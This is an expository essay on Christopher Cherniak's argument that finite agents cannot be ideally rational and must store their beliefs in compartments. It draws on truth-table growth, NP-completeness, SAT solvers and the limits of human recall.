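# Cherniak's argument that finite agents need compartmentalized memory

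## Finite agents and the idea of minimal rationality

In the philosophy of mind, Christopher Cherniak argued for compartmentalized memory. He held that an agent with limited time and limited powers of thought, once it has a great many beliefs, needs to store them in groups that it seldom recalls together, and that the resulting mistakes are worth accepting. In one of his examples, a man called Smith wants to know whether a petrol tank is empty, so he holds a lit match nearby and looks in. Smith does not want to die. He believes that a flame can ignite petrol, and he also believes that the match has a flame, since he would never touch the tip, but he doesn't put the two beliefs together.

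Cherniak (1983), in *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory*, explained the lapse by how Smith's memory is organized. Smith needed light, so he searched his beliefs about sources of illumination, which included the match. His belief that flames ignite petrol was stored separately, with his beliefs about starting fires, and nothing prompted him to check those. Cherniak remarked that newspapers often carry similar stories, and a character in Faulkner's novel *The Town* dies in roughly this way.

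Cherniak is professor emeritus of philosophy at the University of Maryland. He has worked on the theory of knowledge and on neuroanatomy, where he built models of optimal wiring in the brain. An interest in agents with bounded resources connects the two. He developed his account of rationality in four papers between 1981 and 1984 and in a book, *Minimal Rationality* (MIT Press, 1986).

Cherniak (1981) began *Minimal Rationality*, a paper with the same title as the later book, with a question about how we predict what people will do. Sherlock Holmes wants to find a photograph that an opponent has hidden. He has Watson throw a smoke bomb into the room and shout "fire", and the opponent runs to the hiding place. Holmes could foresee this because he assumed the opponent wanted to keep the photograph, believed fire would destroy it, and would act on that desire and belief. Pedestrians risk their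 lives on the same kind of prediction whenever they step in front of a motorist.

We can explain and predict people's actions from their beliefs and desires only if they act fairly sensibly on them. Cherniak thought philosophers of the time tended to assume that people act perfectly sensibly. Since nobody does, those philosophers found it hard to see how a theory of beliefs could be true of anyone. Daniel Dennett treated beliefs as something like useful fictions, and Donald Davidson denied that explanations in terms of belief could give accurate predictions. Cherniak thought the assumption of perfect rationality caused the trouble, and he asked how much rationality a creature needs to have beliefs at all.

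### Two memory stores and the compartment

Cherniak treats everything an agent believes at a time, its belief set, as a set of sentences, and an inference as the addition of a sentence to that set. He admits that this is an idealization. A belief set is consistent if all its sentences could be true together. Some inconsistencies are plain, as when someone believes both a sentence and its denial. Others are tacit, as when someone believes "if it rains, the dam will break", "it is raining" and "the dam will not break", which cannot all be true, though no two of them conflict.

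Cherniak takes his model of memory from psychologists, who had used some version of it for at least a century. Short-term memory holds what the person is thinking about now, consciously or not. Cherniak gives its capacity as about six "chunks", or meaningful units such as words, and an item lasts there for less than half a minute unless the person rehearses it. (The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* cites later work by the psychologist Nelson Cowan that puts the capacity nearer four.) Long-term memory has no practical size limit and holds nearly all of a person's beliefs at any moment. Recall copies an item from long-term into short-term memory without erasing the original.

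The argument depends on where reasoning happens. Beliefs can serve as premises, be compared for consistency, and influence action only while they are active, meaning that they are in short-term memory. Beliefs in long-term memory are close to inert until the person recalls them. Cherniak allows for complications, including degrees of activation, several special-purpose working memories, and stored items that change between learning and recall. He needs only the weaker claim that far less processing happens in long-term memory. He also says that the model describes human beings and need not hold for every rational agent.

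The model accounts for a common failure of reasoning. Suppose Jones proves at one stage of a long derivation that *a* = *b*, and at another that *b* = *c*. He would assent to either equation if asked. But when he wonders whether *a* = *c*, he may be unable to work it out, because the two equations are not both in his short-term memory at that moment.

To explain Smith's case, Cherniak also appeals to how long-term memory is organized, and he introduces the idea of compartments. Two items are in different compartments if they tend not to be recalled together. This definition describes patterns of recall and doesn't commit him to a physical partition in the brain. Compartmentalization also comes in degrees. One agent's memory may have more compartments than another's, or two agents' memories may have the same pattern of compartments but differ in permeability, which is how likely beliefs from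 different compartments are to be recalled together. Because the definition applies to pairs of items, compartments can have blurred edges. For example, *a* might often be recalled with *b*, and *b* with *c*, while *a* and *c* are almost never recalled together.

Careful scientists show the same pattern. Cherniak reports that at least a decade before Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin, many microbiologists knew that moulds cause clear spots in cultures of bacteria and that a clear spot means no bacterial growth. Yet they did not consider that moulds might release something that kills bacteria. Cherniak guesses that they had filed the fact about moulds under practical laboratory lore, as a nuisance, and the fact about clear spots under theory.

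Smith could also be described as thinking of the match, at the fatal moment, only as a source of light, with no opinion about whether it could ignite anything. He then wouldn't hold the two beliefs at once, so he wouldn't have failed to combine them. Cherniak replies that this would turn ordinary people into chronic waverers. People often act on a belief, overlook it, then act on it again, and on this account they would have changed their minds twice for no reason. On the filing explanation, Smith has one stable belief that he sometimes fails to recall, and the explanation also accounts for when he fails. Cherniak suspects that the rival description appeals mainly to people who already think that a believer must draw every useful conclusion. That seems right, and it means that the rest of the theory depends on the case against ideal rationality.

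### The ideals that no finite agent can meet

Cherniak uses the term "finitary predicament" for the human situation of having fixed limits on cognitive capacities and available time. Unlike Turing machines, the abstract computers of logic, no actual person has potentially infinite memory and computing time. Even a creature with the resources of the entire galaxy, and all the time until the heat death of the universe, would be in the same predicament.

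Herbert Simon had already proposed in 1955 to replace "the global rationality of economic man" with behaviour that organisms could manage with the information and computing power they actually have, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*. Cherniak cites Simon with approval, but Simon was concerned with how people choose, and Cherniak applied the idea to the theory of what it is to have a belief.

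He rejects three conditions that philosophers had placed, often tacitly, on anyone who has beliefs:

- **Deductive closure.** The agent believes every logical consequence of its beliefs.
- **Ideal inference.** The agent makes every sound inference from its beliefs that is "apparently appropriate", meaning that by the agent's own lights the inference would help it to get what it wants.
- **Ideal consistency.** Whenever an inconsistency arises in its belief set, the agent eliminates it.

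The most extreme rationality condition is deductive closure, which requires an agent to believe everything that follows from its beliefs. Any belief has infinitely many consequences, and most of them are too long for anyone to state in a lifetime. Jaakko Hintikka adopted the condition in *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), the founding work of the logic of knowledge. He said that his system applied to the actual world only so far as that world resembled one in which everybody follows out the consequences of what they know, which Cherniak takes to mean "not at all".

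Ideal inference looks much more reasonable because it lets the agent ignore useless consequences, but useful consequences can also be out of reach. Many people have wanted all their lives to know whether Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, follows from the axioms of number theory, and in 1981 nobody knew. An ideal reasoner who wanted the answer would have it if its axioms settled the matter.

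Cherniak raises three objections to both ideal inference and ideal consistency. The first is that we do not use these conditions when we ascribe beliefs. We still say that a mathematician accepts the axioms when she has not derived Goldbach's conjecture from them, and we still credit a person with beliefs after finding one contradiction among them.

Cherniak calls the insistence on ideal rationality conditions "a sulk because of human finitude". No human meets these conditions, so if belief required them, no human would have beliefs, and we could no longer predict people as Holmes did. Predicting people from their neurons alone is not a practical substitute.

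The remaining complaint is that even trying to meet the ideal would be irrational. A person who set out to make every useful inference, or to remove every inconsistency, would use up hours that she needs for other things, including staying alive. The ideal therefore fails even as a target that nobody reaches but better thinkers come closer to. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the idea of such a target with the reflective adult, who checks more beliefs for consistency than a child does and seems more rational for it. Cherniak can accept this comparison, because checking more is often better, but past some point it is worse, and the ideal requires checking far beyond that point.

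Cherniak thinks ideal rationality is often more like phlogiston, the imaginary substance chemists once used to explain burning, than like the perfectly elastic spheres of the ideal gas laws, which a defender might cite as a similarly harmless simplification. Where the best action depends on a hard deduction, an agent may have no better than a chance probability of choosing it, so the theory is not even roughly true. Hooker (1994), in *Idealisation, naturalism, and rationality*, draws on the philosophy of science to distinguish idealizations that only simplify quantities, which a scientist can reverse later, from irreversible ones that eliminate features of the thing itself. If ideal rationality is irreversible, no small correction will make the theory fit finite agents.

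According to Cherniak, the poor fit went unnoticed because the theorist is finite too. He cannot spot the difficult inferences that his subjects miss, so they look to him like ideal reasoners, and in practice he predicts only the inferences that people find easy.

### Some, but not all

Cherniak's replacement is the minimal general rationality condition, which says that an agent with a particular set of beliefs and desires would attempt some, but not necessarily all, of the apparently appropriate actions. Two narrower conditions follow from it. The minimal inference condition is that the agent would make some, but not necessarily all, of the apparently appropriate sound inferences from its beliefs. The minimal consistency condition is that if inconsistencies arose in its beliefs, the agent would eliminate some, but not necessarily all, of them.

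He argues for these conditions by elimination. Either having beliefs requires no rationality, or it requires perfect rationality, or it requires something in between.

Having beliefs must require some rationality, because we predict what people will do from their beliefs. If it required none, a person would believe whatever he would assent to, and nothing would follow about what else he would do. He might believe that the dam will break if it rains, believe that it is raining, know that he lives below the dam, want to survive, and never conclude that he should run. Any action would be as likely as any other, and no behaviour could count against the claim that he has those beliefs. Having beliefs also requires some consistency, because an agent with unlimited contradictions might always act on the opposite of the belief we have ascribed to it. The finitary predicament rules out perfect rationality,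 so the requirement must lie somewhere between none and perfection.

The argument's logic is hard to fault, since the three options are exhaustive. The premise open to doubt is that we can predict what people do from their beliefs because they actually have those beliefs. A philosopher who considers beliefs useful fictions will accept that the predictions succeed but deny that this is the reason. Cherniak answers that beliefs had to be treated as fictions only to preserve the ideal rationality conditions.

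The argument also leaves a wide range between no rationality and perfect rationality. Requiring only "some" appropriate actions would admit a creature that moves at random, since given enough time it will do some of the things that suit any set of beliefs. Cherniak therefore adds a requirement of "negative rationality", under which the agent must also refrain from enough of the actions that are inappropriate to its beliefs. In a 1990 review, Kwame Anthony Appiah still wondered whether the constraints were rich enough to characterize an agent. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this worry more concrete with the example of a reasoner who eliminates a few inconsistencies, and only on Tuesdays, yet satisfies the minimal consistency condition. The example is less damaging than it seems, because Cherniak offers the conditions as necessary for having beliefs, not as sufficient, so the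 Tuesday reasoner may meet this condition and fail others.

Dennett had already asked a related question: if the standard is less than perfection, "what will guide our choice?" Cherniak concedes that the conditions are vague. No single inference decides whether someone has beliefs. The person may fail to make almost any of the inferences in a cluster, so long as they don't fail to make all of them. He defends the vagueness on practical grounds. One can warn a guest not to sit on a fragile antique chair without measuring how fragile it is, and measuring it would delay the warning until the guest had sat down.

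Adding some psychology reduces the vagueness, however. For example, a theory of feasible inferences ranks inferences by how hard they are for the reasoner. Most people easily infer "if not *q* then not *p*" from "if *p* then *q*". Far fewer would infer "if everything is F, then everything is G" from "there is something such that, if it is F, then everything is G", though that inference is equally valid. Failing to make the harder inference counts only slightly against someone's being a believer.

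How hard an inference is may vary from one kind of agent to another. In the 1981 paper in *Mind*, Cherniak left open whether every believer must be able to make certain obvious inferences, such as inferring "*q*" from "if *p* then *q*" and "*p*". In the companion paper, *Feasible Inferences* (1981), he concluded that an agent must be able to make some inferences, but no particular one. Evnine disputes this in *The Universality of Logic*. He holds that all rational creatures share some logical abilities, so no correct ranking of inferences by difficulty could put these out of a rational creature's reach. The case for compartments does not depend on this dispute, because it needs only the shared premise that a believer must make some inferences and remove some inconsistencies. Smets and Solaki have since adopted this weaker standard in logic for agents who are competent but fallible, and for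 whom each step of reasoning takes time and effort.

The other addition is the theory of memory. Suppose a man has in mind both that his trumpet playing always angers the landlord and that he is playing now. If he cannot conclude that the landlord will be angry, something is badly wrong, and we would doubt that he really had both thoughts in mind. The same failure is unremarkable if one of the beliefs is dormant. So there are in effect two minimal inference conditions, a strict one for active beliefs and a lax one for the rest. To predict a person's behavior, we therefore need to know what they are likely to recall, and when.

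These theories may describe the typical human, but people differ. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether Alice must believe a conclusion that is obvious to her but not to most people. Cherniak says the standard depends on the psychology of the particular subject, so Alice would be judged by her own abilities. But in everyday life we seldom have a theory of a particular person's psychology, so we rely on the typical case.

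### Having beliefs and reasoning well

The conditions so far concern what an agent must do to count as having beliefs. Cherniak sets a higher standard for what it ought to do. To be what he calls "pragmatically rational", an agent must make all the sound inferences that are feasible for it and apparently useful to it, and no others. Hintikka had claimed that it is indefensible to believe *p* and not believe something that *p* implies. On Cherniak's view, a critic must also ask whether the agent could have made the inference and whether it had any reason to make it. Most sound inferences are a waste of time, so it is rational not to make them.

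People often fall short of even this practical standard and have beliefs all the same. A mathematician may have proved that *p* implies *q*, may just have proved *p*, and may need *q* for the next step, without yet noticing that she has it. She ought to have made the inference. Her failure to make it is no evidence that she doesn't believe *p*. The conditions on inference, from the most demanding to the least, are these:

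| Inferences the agent makes | Condition | Can a human meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Every sound one | Deductive closure | No |
| Every sound one that seems useful | Ideal inference | No |
| Every sound one that seems useful and is feasible | Pragmatic rationality | At times, but people are forgetful and careless |
| Some of those that seem useful, with a stricter standard for active beliefs | Minimal inference | Yes, and anyone with beliefs does |
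| None | None: believing is just assenting | Yes, but then beliefs predict nothing |

The difference between what a believer must do and what it ought to do matters for memory, because a lapse like Smith's can be a mistake in that instance and still result from a sensible way of storing beliefs.

Cherniak draws two separate arguments from this starting point. The first is that checking a large belief set for consistency takes so much computation that no finite agent can do it completely. This is an argument against ideal consistency, and it would apply equally to an agent that kept all its beliefs in a single undivided store. The second is about recall. An agent that reasons in a small short-term memory has to find the right beliefs in a very large store in time to use them, and it cannot search the whole store in that time. Cherniak bases his conclusion that an agent like us must divide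 its memory into compartments only on the argument about recall.

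## Why a large set of beliefs cannot be checked for consistency

Cherniak's argument about consistency starts from the truth table, a test taught in introductory logic. The table has one row for each way a group of basic propositions could be true or false. A set of sentences built from those propositions is consistent if all the sentences are true in at least one row.

The three sentences about rain and the dam contain only two basic propositions, "it is raining" and "the dam will break", so their truth table has four rows. In this logic, an "if" sentence is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false.

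| It is raining | The dam will break | "If it rains, the dam will break" | "It is raining" | "The dam will not break" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true | false |
| true | false | false | true | true |
| false | true | true | false | false |
| false | false | true | false | true |

No row has "true" in all of the last three columns, so the sentences cannot all be true. Anyone who believes all three has made a mistake, although logic alone isn't enough to decide which to give up.

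Each new basic proposition doubles the size of the table, because every old row now appears twice, once with the new proposition true and once with it false. A table for *n* propositions therefore has 2ⁿ rows, which is 1,024 for ten propositions, about a million for twenty and about a billion for thirty. The checker can stop at the first row that makes every sentence true, but an inconsistent set has no such row, so a checker using this method must go through the whole table to be sure that the set is inconsistent.

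### Why comparing pairs is not enough

A checker cannot avoid the table by comparing beliefs two at a time, because this can miss an inconsistency. In the dam example, no two of the three sentences conflict, but the three cannot all be true.

A conflict can go unnoticed in larger groups of beliefs in the same way. Suppose a careful author believes each of the 300 statements in her book, but also believes, because she has made mistakes before, that at least one of them is false. Philosophers call this the preface paradox. Her 301 beliefs cannot all be true, but any 300 of them could be, so checking every group of up to 300 would not reveal the conflict.

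A truth table for 140 propositions has 2¹⁴⁰ rows, or about 1.4 tredecillion, a number with 43 digits. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy mistakes this for the number of pairs that 140 logically independent beliefs make, and credits Cherniak with the observation. There are only 140 × 139 ÷ 2 = 9,730 pairs, and a person who spent ten seconds on each would finish in about 27 hours. But comparing every pair would not establish that the whole set was consistent.

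A person has too many beliefs to check for consistency, even in pairs. In *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science* (1988), Cherniak roughly estimated the size of a person's memory by supposing that someone learns one new thing every minute for seventy years. If the person spends a third of that time in dreamless sleep and forgets nine-tenths of the rest, more than two million memories remain. Two million beliefs make about two trillion pairs, which would take more than 60,000 years to check at one pair per second.

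### The computer that runs for the age of the universe

To show how fast the truth table grows, Cherniak imagined a computer as fast as he could make it without breaking the laws of physics. It checks one row in the time that light takes to cross a proton, and it has been running since the big bang. The calculation appears in the book *Minimal Rationality* and again in the 1988 article, and it goes as follows:

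- Cherniak takes the proton to be 10⁻¹⁵ metres across, so light crosses it in about 3.3 × 10⁻²⁴ seconds. (The article gives this time as 2.9 × 10⁻²³ seconds, apparently a slip, but its total is right.)
- He takes the universe to be 20 billion years old, which is about 6.3 × 10¹⁷ seconds.
- Dividing the age by the crossing time gives about 1.9 × 10⁴¹ rows.
- A table for 137 propositions has about 1.7 × 10⁴¹ rows, and a table for 138 has about 3.5 × 10⁴¹.

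The computer could therefore finish the table for 137 propositions but not the one for 138.

Physicists have since revised both figures, putting the proton's diameter at about 1.68 × 10⁻¹⁵ metres and the age of the universe at about 13.8 billion years. With these numbers the computer can check about 7.8 × 10⁴⁰ rows, enough for 135 propositions but not for 136. The revision makes little difference because doubling the number of rows the computer can check adds only one proposition. Even if one such computer replaced each of the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe, and they divided the table among them, they could handle only about 400 propositions.

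The 138 logically independent propositions in this calculation have to be the basic ones from which the agent builds its beliefs, as "it is raining" and "the dam will break" are in the example above. They can't be the beliefs themselves, because logically independent beliefs could be true or false in any combination, so they would be consistent by definition and wouldn't need checking. A set of 138 beliefs is therefore not always too large to check. Even thousands of beliefs could be checked if they involved only a few dozen basic propositions, or if they were isolated facts that could not conflict.

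The calculation understates the difficulty in one respect, because truth tables ignore the words "all" and "some". Suppose someone believes that all fish have gills, that whales are fish, and that whales have no gills. A truth table treats these as three unrelated propositions, so it has a row in which all three are true. Detecting the conflict takes predicate logic, which represents the inner structure of sentences. In 1936 Alonzo Church proved that no procedure can decide every question of validity in predicate logic. A systematic search for a contradiction will eventually find one if it exists, but otherwise the search may never end. Cherniak noted that standard models of rationality nonetheless require the agent to settle all such questions in finite time, and he was surprised to find no earlier discussion of the point.

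### What Cook proved in 1971

The calculation about the proton shows only that one method is far too slow. A faster method might not need to go through all the rows. Whether such a method could exist is a question for computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* explains that the field's basic distinction is between polynomial and exponential growth. A method runs in polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size *n*, such as *n*². For *n* = 100, *n*² is 10,000, while 2ⁿ is more than 10³⁰. P is the class of problems with a polynomial-time method, and theorists treat these as the problems that computers can feasibly solve. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can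 verify a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if finding one seems to take much longer.

Checking a finite set of beliefs for consistency in propositional logic is the same as satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false makes every sentence in a set true. Satisfiability belongs to NP because a computer can quickly check whether every sentence is true in a given row of the truth table, but finding such a row is difficult because there are so many.

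Stephen Cook, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proved the central result about satisfiability in *The Complexity of Theorem-Proving Procedures* (1971). He showed that a fast method for satisfiability would give a fast method for every problem in NP. His proof describes the workings of a computer in a list of sentences, using basic propositions such as "at step 5 the machine is in state 2" and "at step 5 square 3 of the tape contains a 1". The sentences require that the machine begin with the given input, be in exactly one state at each step, follow its rules from each step to the next, and end by accepting the input.

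These sentences can all be true together exactly when the machine has some way of accepting the input, and a computer can write them out in polynomial time. Anyone with a fast consistency test could therefore solve any problem in NP quickly by translating it into sentences and testing those. Leonid Levin reached the same result independently, and theorists now call a problem NP-complete if it belongs to NP and every other problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time. Another NP-complete problem is deciding whether some route through a list of cities stays within a given mileage.

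Cook acknowledged that he had not proved satisfiability slow to solve. He thought it worth considerable effort to prove that no polynomial-time method exists, and wrote that such a proof "would be a major breakthrough in complexity theory". Most theorists believe that P and NP are different classes, but nobody has proved it, and any argument that consistency checking must be intractable depends on this conjecture.

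Even if the conjecture is true, NP-completeness concerns the worst case. Theorists measure a method by the greatest number of steps it takes on any input of a given size, so a few hard inputs at each size are enough to make a problem count as hard. The result does not establish how hard a typical input is. Cook also pointed out that consistency can always be checked in polynomial time if each sentence is an "or" statement with at most two parts, which includes sentences such as "if it rains, the dam will break". If sentences can have three parts, the problem is as hard as the general one.

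Cherniak brought these results into the debate about rationality in a 1984 paper in the *Journal of Philosophy*, *Computational Complexity and the Universal Acceptance of Logic*, and later in the book. Philosophers had often supposed that a rational agent must reason by rules that are both correct and complete, meaning that they never lead from truths to a falsehood and never miss a valid conclusion. If such rules are too slow to use, rough rules of thumb need not be irrational. Cherniak writes in the book that they avoid "computational paralysis while still doing better than guessing". For example, someone might accept a new belief because no objection comes to mind, which takes a few seconds but sometimes lets a contradiction through.

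### The objection from satisfiability solvers

Since Cherniak wrote, programmers have become very good at solving satisfiability problems. Engineers who verify computer chips and software now use solvers on formulas with hundreds of thousands or millions of basic propositions, often getting an answer within hours. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a solver to show that, if you colour each whole number from 1 to 7,825 red or blue, some three numbers of the same colour must satisfy *a*² + *b*² = *c*². A table of all the colourings would have had 2⁷⁸²⁵ rows, a number with 2,356 digits. The solver took about two days on 800 processor cores.

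A solver rules out many rows of the table at once instead of checking each one. It tentatively sets one proposition to true or false and works out which other propositions must then be true or false. If this leads to a contradiction, the solver records the combination of choices that caused it and rules out every row containing that combination. In the dam example, "it is raining" forces "the dam will break", which contradicts the remaining sentence, so the solver finds the inconsistency without trying any rows. With a large formula, one recorded combination may rule out trillions of rows.

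So the figure of 138 propositions applies to the truth-table method, and it greatly overstates how hard the problem is at that size. This is true even for the worst cases of one important type, in which each sentence is an "or" statement with at most three parts. For n propositions, the best methods with a proven limit need a number of steps that grows roughly as 1.31ⁿ, while the truth table needs 2ⁿ. For 138 propositions that is about 10¹⁶ steps, which a large modern computer could perform. Cherniak's ideal computer, which takes one step in the time light takes to cross a proton, could check about 350 propositions with such a method, compared with 135 using the truth table.

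The growth is still exponential, and solvers are not guaranteed to be fast. Cook had studied the Davis-Putnam procedure of 1960, an ancestor of today's solvers, and reported that he could not find a series of examples on which it must take more than polynomial time. Armin Haken supplied one in 1985, using the claim that *n* + 1 pigeons can each have a hole to themselves when there are only *n* holes. The claim is obviously false, but Haken proved that the style of reasoning behind the Davis-Putnam procedure, which is also at the core of most modern solvers, needs exponentially many steps to refute it. Solvers do well on formulas about chips because this reasoning can exploit their structure, but they may fail on a formula of a few hundred propositions that lacks such structure.

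### Whether human beliefs are an easy case

The objection therefore depends on whether a person's beliefs resemble the formulas that engineers get from chips. In some ways they probably do. Many beliefs are facts, such as where an aunt lives, that bear on few others. Many general beliefs have the form "if *p* and *q*, then *r*", and a computer can check any set of such rules and plain facts in time proportional to its length. The difficulty returns when beliefs of the form "either *p* or *q*" combine with others.

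In the 1980s Hector Levesque and Ronald Brachman, who studied how to represent knowledge in computers, drew a practical lesson from this kind of contrast. They recommended restricting the language in which a system stores its knowledge, so that the system can draw conclusions quickly and still be sure of getting them right. Such a system can't express everything a person might believe. For example, it might be able to record that the butler committed a murder, but not that either the butler or the gardener did. A designer could avoid the problem this way, but people do hold beliefs like that, so we can't conclude that human beings have avoided it.

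Levesque also distinguished an agent's explicit beliefs from its implicit beliefs, which the explicit ones entail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites him among those who respond to the complexity results by saying that standard logics of knowledge describe something like what is knowable in principle. Those who respond this way can keep the logics as descriptions of an ideal, but they concede Cherniak's point about the beliefs people actually hold.

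Cherniak thought a mind was more likely to be a kludge, a patchwork of makeshift parts, than neatly organized, and he emphasized how widely beliefs depend on one another. A chip is orderly because engineers designed it in modules and wanted to be able to test it, but nobody designed a person's beliefs. This is a reason to expect that some sets of beliefs are hard to check for consistency, but it does not show that such sets are common, since an untidy set can still be easy to check.

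Cherniak also saw a problem with appealing to the typical case. In the 1980s mathematicians were showing that some methods that are very slow in the worst case are usually fast. Stephen Smale, for instance, had proved that the inputs on which the simplex algorithm, a standard method for allocating resources, runs slowly are in a sense rare. But such a proof has to assume something about which inputs are likely to arise. He quotes the computer scientist Richard Karp, who worked on these proofs: "How do you choose the probability distributions?" Nobody knows how to choose them for human beliefs, or has even written out one person's beliefs as formulas that a solver could read. Douglas Lenat estimated in the 1980s that encoding the common-sense knowledge in a one-volume encyclopedia would take about 300 programmer-years.

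Even the easiest consistency check has to look at every belief at least once. A person who reviewed two million beliefs at one per second, without sleeping, would need 23 days, and would acquire thousands of new beliefs in that time. So for human beings the case against ideal consistency does not depend on any unproved conjecture. Complexity theory matters more for an agent that thinks as fast as a computer, which could review two million beliefs in a moment. NP-completeness does not rule out a solver that can check most of what a person believes, and such a solver would not be surprising, so the agent might often succeed. But as far as anyone knows, it has no method that is sure to finish in a reasonable time.

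Starting with a few obviously consistent beliefs and testing each new one before accepting it helps in ordinary cases, but in the worst case a single new belief can still force an agent to check the whole set. Suppose a man remembers a confusing night and believes, about each of a thousand things he seemed to see, "either I was dreaming or this happened." These beliefs are plainly consistent, since he may have been dreaming. Then someone tells him he was awake. To know whether this is consistent with his other beliefs, he must find out whether all thousand events could have happened together, which requires the full check he was trying to avoid.

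Cherniak's argument shows that a finite agent with many beliefs has no guarantee that they are consistent, so he requires only minimal consistency.

None of this requires the agent to divide its memory, and dividing it would not make a belief set consistent. If the three beliefs about the dam were stored in separate compartments, each compartment would pass its own check, but the three would still conflict.

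Cherniak's 1988 article describes one way that compartments help an agent with contradictory beliefs. In classical logic every sentence follows from a contradiction, so an agent that drew all the consequences of an inconsistent belief set would believe everything. Cherniak therefore counts compartments among the mind's "valuable quarantines on bug propagation". But an agent with a single memory store could get much the same protection by drawing few inferences, so the case for compartments still rests on the limits of recall.

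## From limited recall to compartments

Cherniak made the argument about recall in his 1983 paper on the structure of human memory. Written as a list, it has six steps:

1. An agent can reason from its beliefs, or compare them with one another, only while they are active.
2. It can therefore act on its beliefs only if it recalls the relevant ones in time.
3. If it recalled nothing from long-term memory, or recalled items at random, it would have no beliefs at all.
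4. It cannot look through its whole long-term memory each time it has a decision to make, because the store is too large.
5. It must therefore search only part of the store, and must choose that part better than chance would.
6. To do this, it must keep its beliefs in groups arranged by subject.

These groups are the compartments. This argument does not depend on the difficulty of checking consistency, because someone whose beliefs were all true, and therefore consistent, would still need to find the right ones in time.

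### Active beliefs and the stricter standard

Jones has proved that *a* = *b* and that *b* = *c* but cannot see that *a* = *c*. His case illustrates the first two steps. The two equations are not active at the same time, which could happen even if his long-term memory had no compartments.

Failing to connect two beliefs can also lead to a new mistake. In *Minimal Rationality and the Web of Questions*, Hoek describes Joe, who knows that he has to go to Sarah's birthday party and that her birthday is this Wednesday, but has not put the two together. He finds nothing in his diary for Wednesday evening and concludes that he is free. This new belief conflicts with the two he failed to connect.

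We hold active beliefs to a stricter standard, as with the trumpet player and his landlord. Suppose a colleague asks Jones whether he realizes he has proved both equations, and Jones still claims not to see that *a* = *c*. Cherniak thinks we would suspect that Jones was insincere, or that he had misunderstood the question and never thought of the two equations together.

Cherniak argues that any creature with a similar pair of memory stores must meet this stricter standard, so it is not just a habit of everyday talk about minds. Beliefs in long-term memory barely interact, so unnoticed conflicts and undrawn conclusions accumulate there as the creature learns new things. It can resolve those conflicts and draw those conclusions only while the beliefs concerned are active. If it handled its active beliefs no better than the minimum required of the whole set, it would not make up for its neglect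 of the rest, and the whole set would fall below the minimum. Similarly, a gardener who can weed only one bed at a time has to leave it cleaner than the garden needs to be on average, because weeds are growing in the other beds.

The psychologist William McGuire had looked to experiments to find out whether merely asking people to state their beliefs makes those beliefs more consistent. Cherniak thinks some effect of this kind is unavoidable in a creature with two such stores, whereas the capacity of human short-term memory, about six items rather than twelve, is an accident of human psychology. His reasoning seems sound as long as the large store really is nearly inert. A creature whose stored beliefs could correct one another while it attended to something else would not need a higher standard for its active beliefs. The argument concerns how a creature handles active beliefs in general,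 so it allows for an occasional blunder with two beliefs that are both in mind.

### Why recall must do better than chance

An agent that never recalled anything from long-term memory would not really have one, since nothing stored there could affect what the agent did. The next worst case is an agent that recalls things at random. Cherniak supposes that this agent reasons perfectly about whatever is in its short-term memory, but its actions would still bear no sensible relation to its stored beliefs.

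Random recall would be far too slow for Smith, who has only a few seconds. Cherniak's 1988 article estimates two million stored memories. If short-term memory has room for six, a random draw has about one chance in 130 billion of containing both of two particular beliefs. An agent that made a fresh draw every half minute would wait, on average, more than 120,000 years for the pair to turn up together.

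In the 1981 paper, Cherniak described a creature with a similar defect. From a sentence *p* it deduces "*p* and *p*", then "*p* and *p* and *p*", and so on. Each inference is valid, but none helps the creature decide what to do, and Cherniak denied that the creature could have beliefs.

An agent with random recall would still have half a dozen active beliefs at any moment, but Cherniak holds that this is too few. He says nobody could have only the belief that 2 + 2 = 4, because a set of beliefs must reach a "critical mass" before it includes any beliefs at all. This is a substantial claim about belief that a philosopher could reject. Even then, the rest of the argument would survive in a milder form, since random recall would still make a large memory useless.

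Recall doesn't have to be perfect, however. Smith's recall fails at the petrol tank, but he still has beliefs because it works well enough at other times.

### Searching part of the store

Cherniak argues that people cannot search everything they have stored in memory, because they have too many beliefs and the chance to act often passes before such a search could finish. He adds that people evidently don't search this way, since they often fail to recall things they know. A better memory wouldn't solve the problem, because someone who never forgot anything would have even more to search.

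Cherniak obscures the point by illustrating exhaustive search with a much harder task. He imagines checking each new belief for consistency with every subset of existing beliefs. Two million beliefs have 2²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ subsets, so this is the infeasible task from his other argument. To find one relevant belief, an agent needs to look at each stored item only once. To search all two million in five seconds, Smith would have to look at 400,000 beliefs a second, which a computer can do but a person cannot. Whether exhaustive search is too slow therefore depends on the size of the store, the speed of the search and the time available.

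Speed helps less when an agent needs a combination of beliefs. Two beliefs might settle a question together even though neither seems relevant alone, and there are far more pairs than single beliefs. An agent fast enough to review its beliefs one at a time could still miss a useful pair.

An agent that can't search all of its memory has to search selectively. David Hume noticed this in the eighteenth century, writing that since we usually cannot bring to mind every idea a word applies to, we "abridge that work by a more partial consideration". A partial search sometimes turns up useless beliefs and sometimes misses useful ones. Cherniak accepts both kinds of error, because an agent could avoid them all only by knowing in advance what it was going to find. He requires only that the agent do better than it would by searching an arbitrary part of its memory. If Smith looked through a randomly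 chosen hundredth of his beliefs, he would have one chance in a hundred of finding the belief that flames ignite petrol.

### From partial search to groups

To beat those odds, Cherniak says, an agent must store beliefs in groups by subject, so that a belief is more likely to be relevant to others in its own group than to beliefs elsewhere. The agent can then search one group thoroughly and ignore the rest. (How it finds the right group is a separate problem.)

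Which beliefs belong together depends partly on the agent. Suppose that *p* and *q* together imply *r*. An agent that would find it useful to know *r* has a reason to keep *p* and *q* in the same group, while an agent with no interest in *r* lacks that reason. Two rational agents could therefore group the same beliefs differently. Cherniak makes an exception for inconsistent beliefs, which he thinks are relevant to one another whatever the agent wants, because every agent has to maintain some consistency. This exception gives the agent little practical guidance, because it would have to discover that its beliefs conflicted before it could deliberately file them together, and by then it could give one up.

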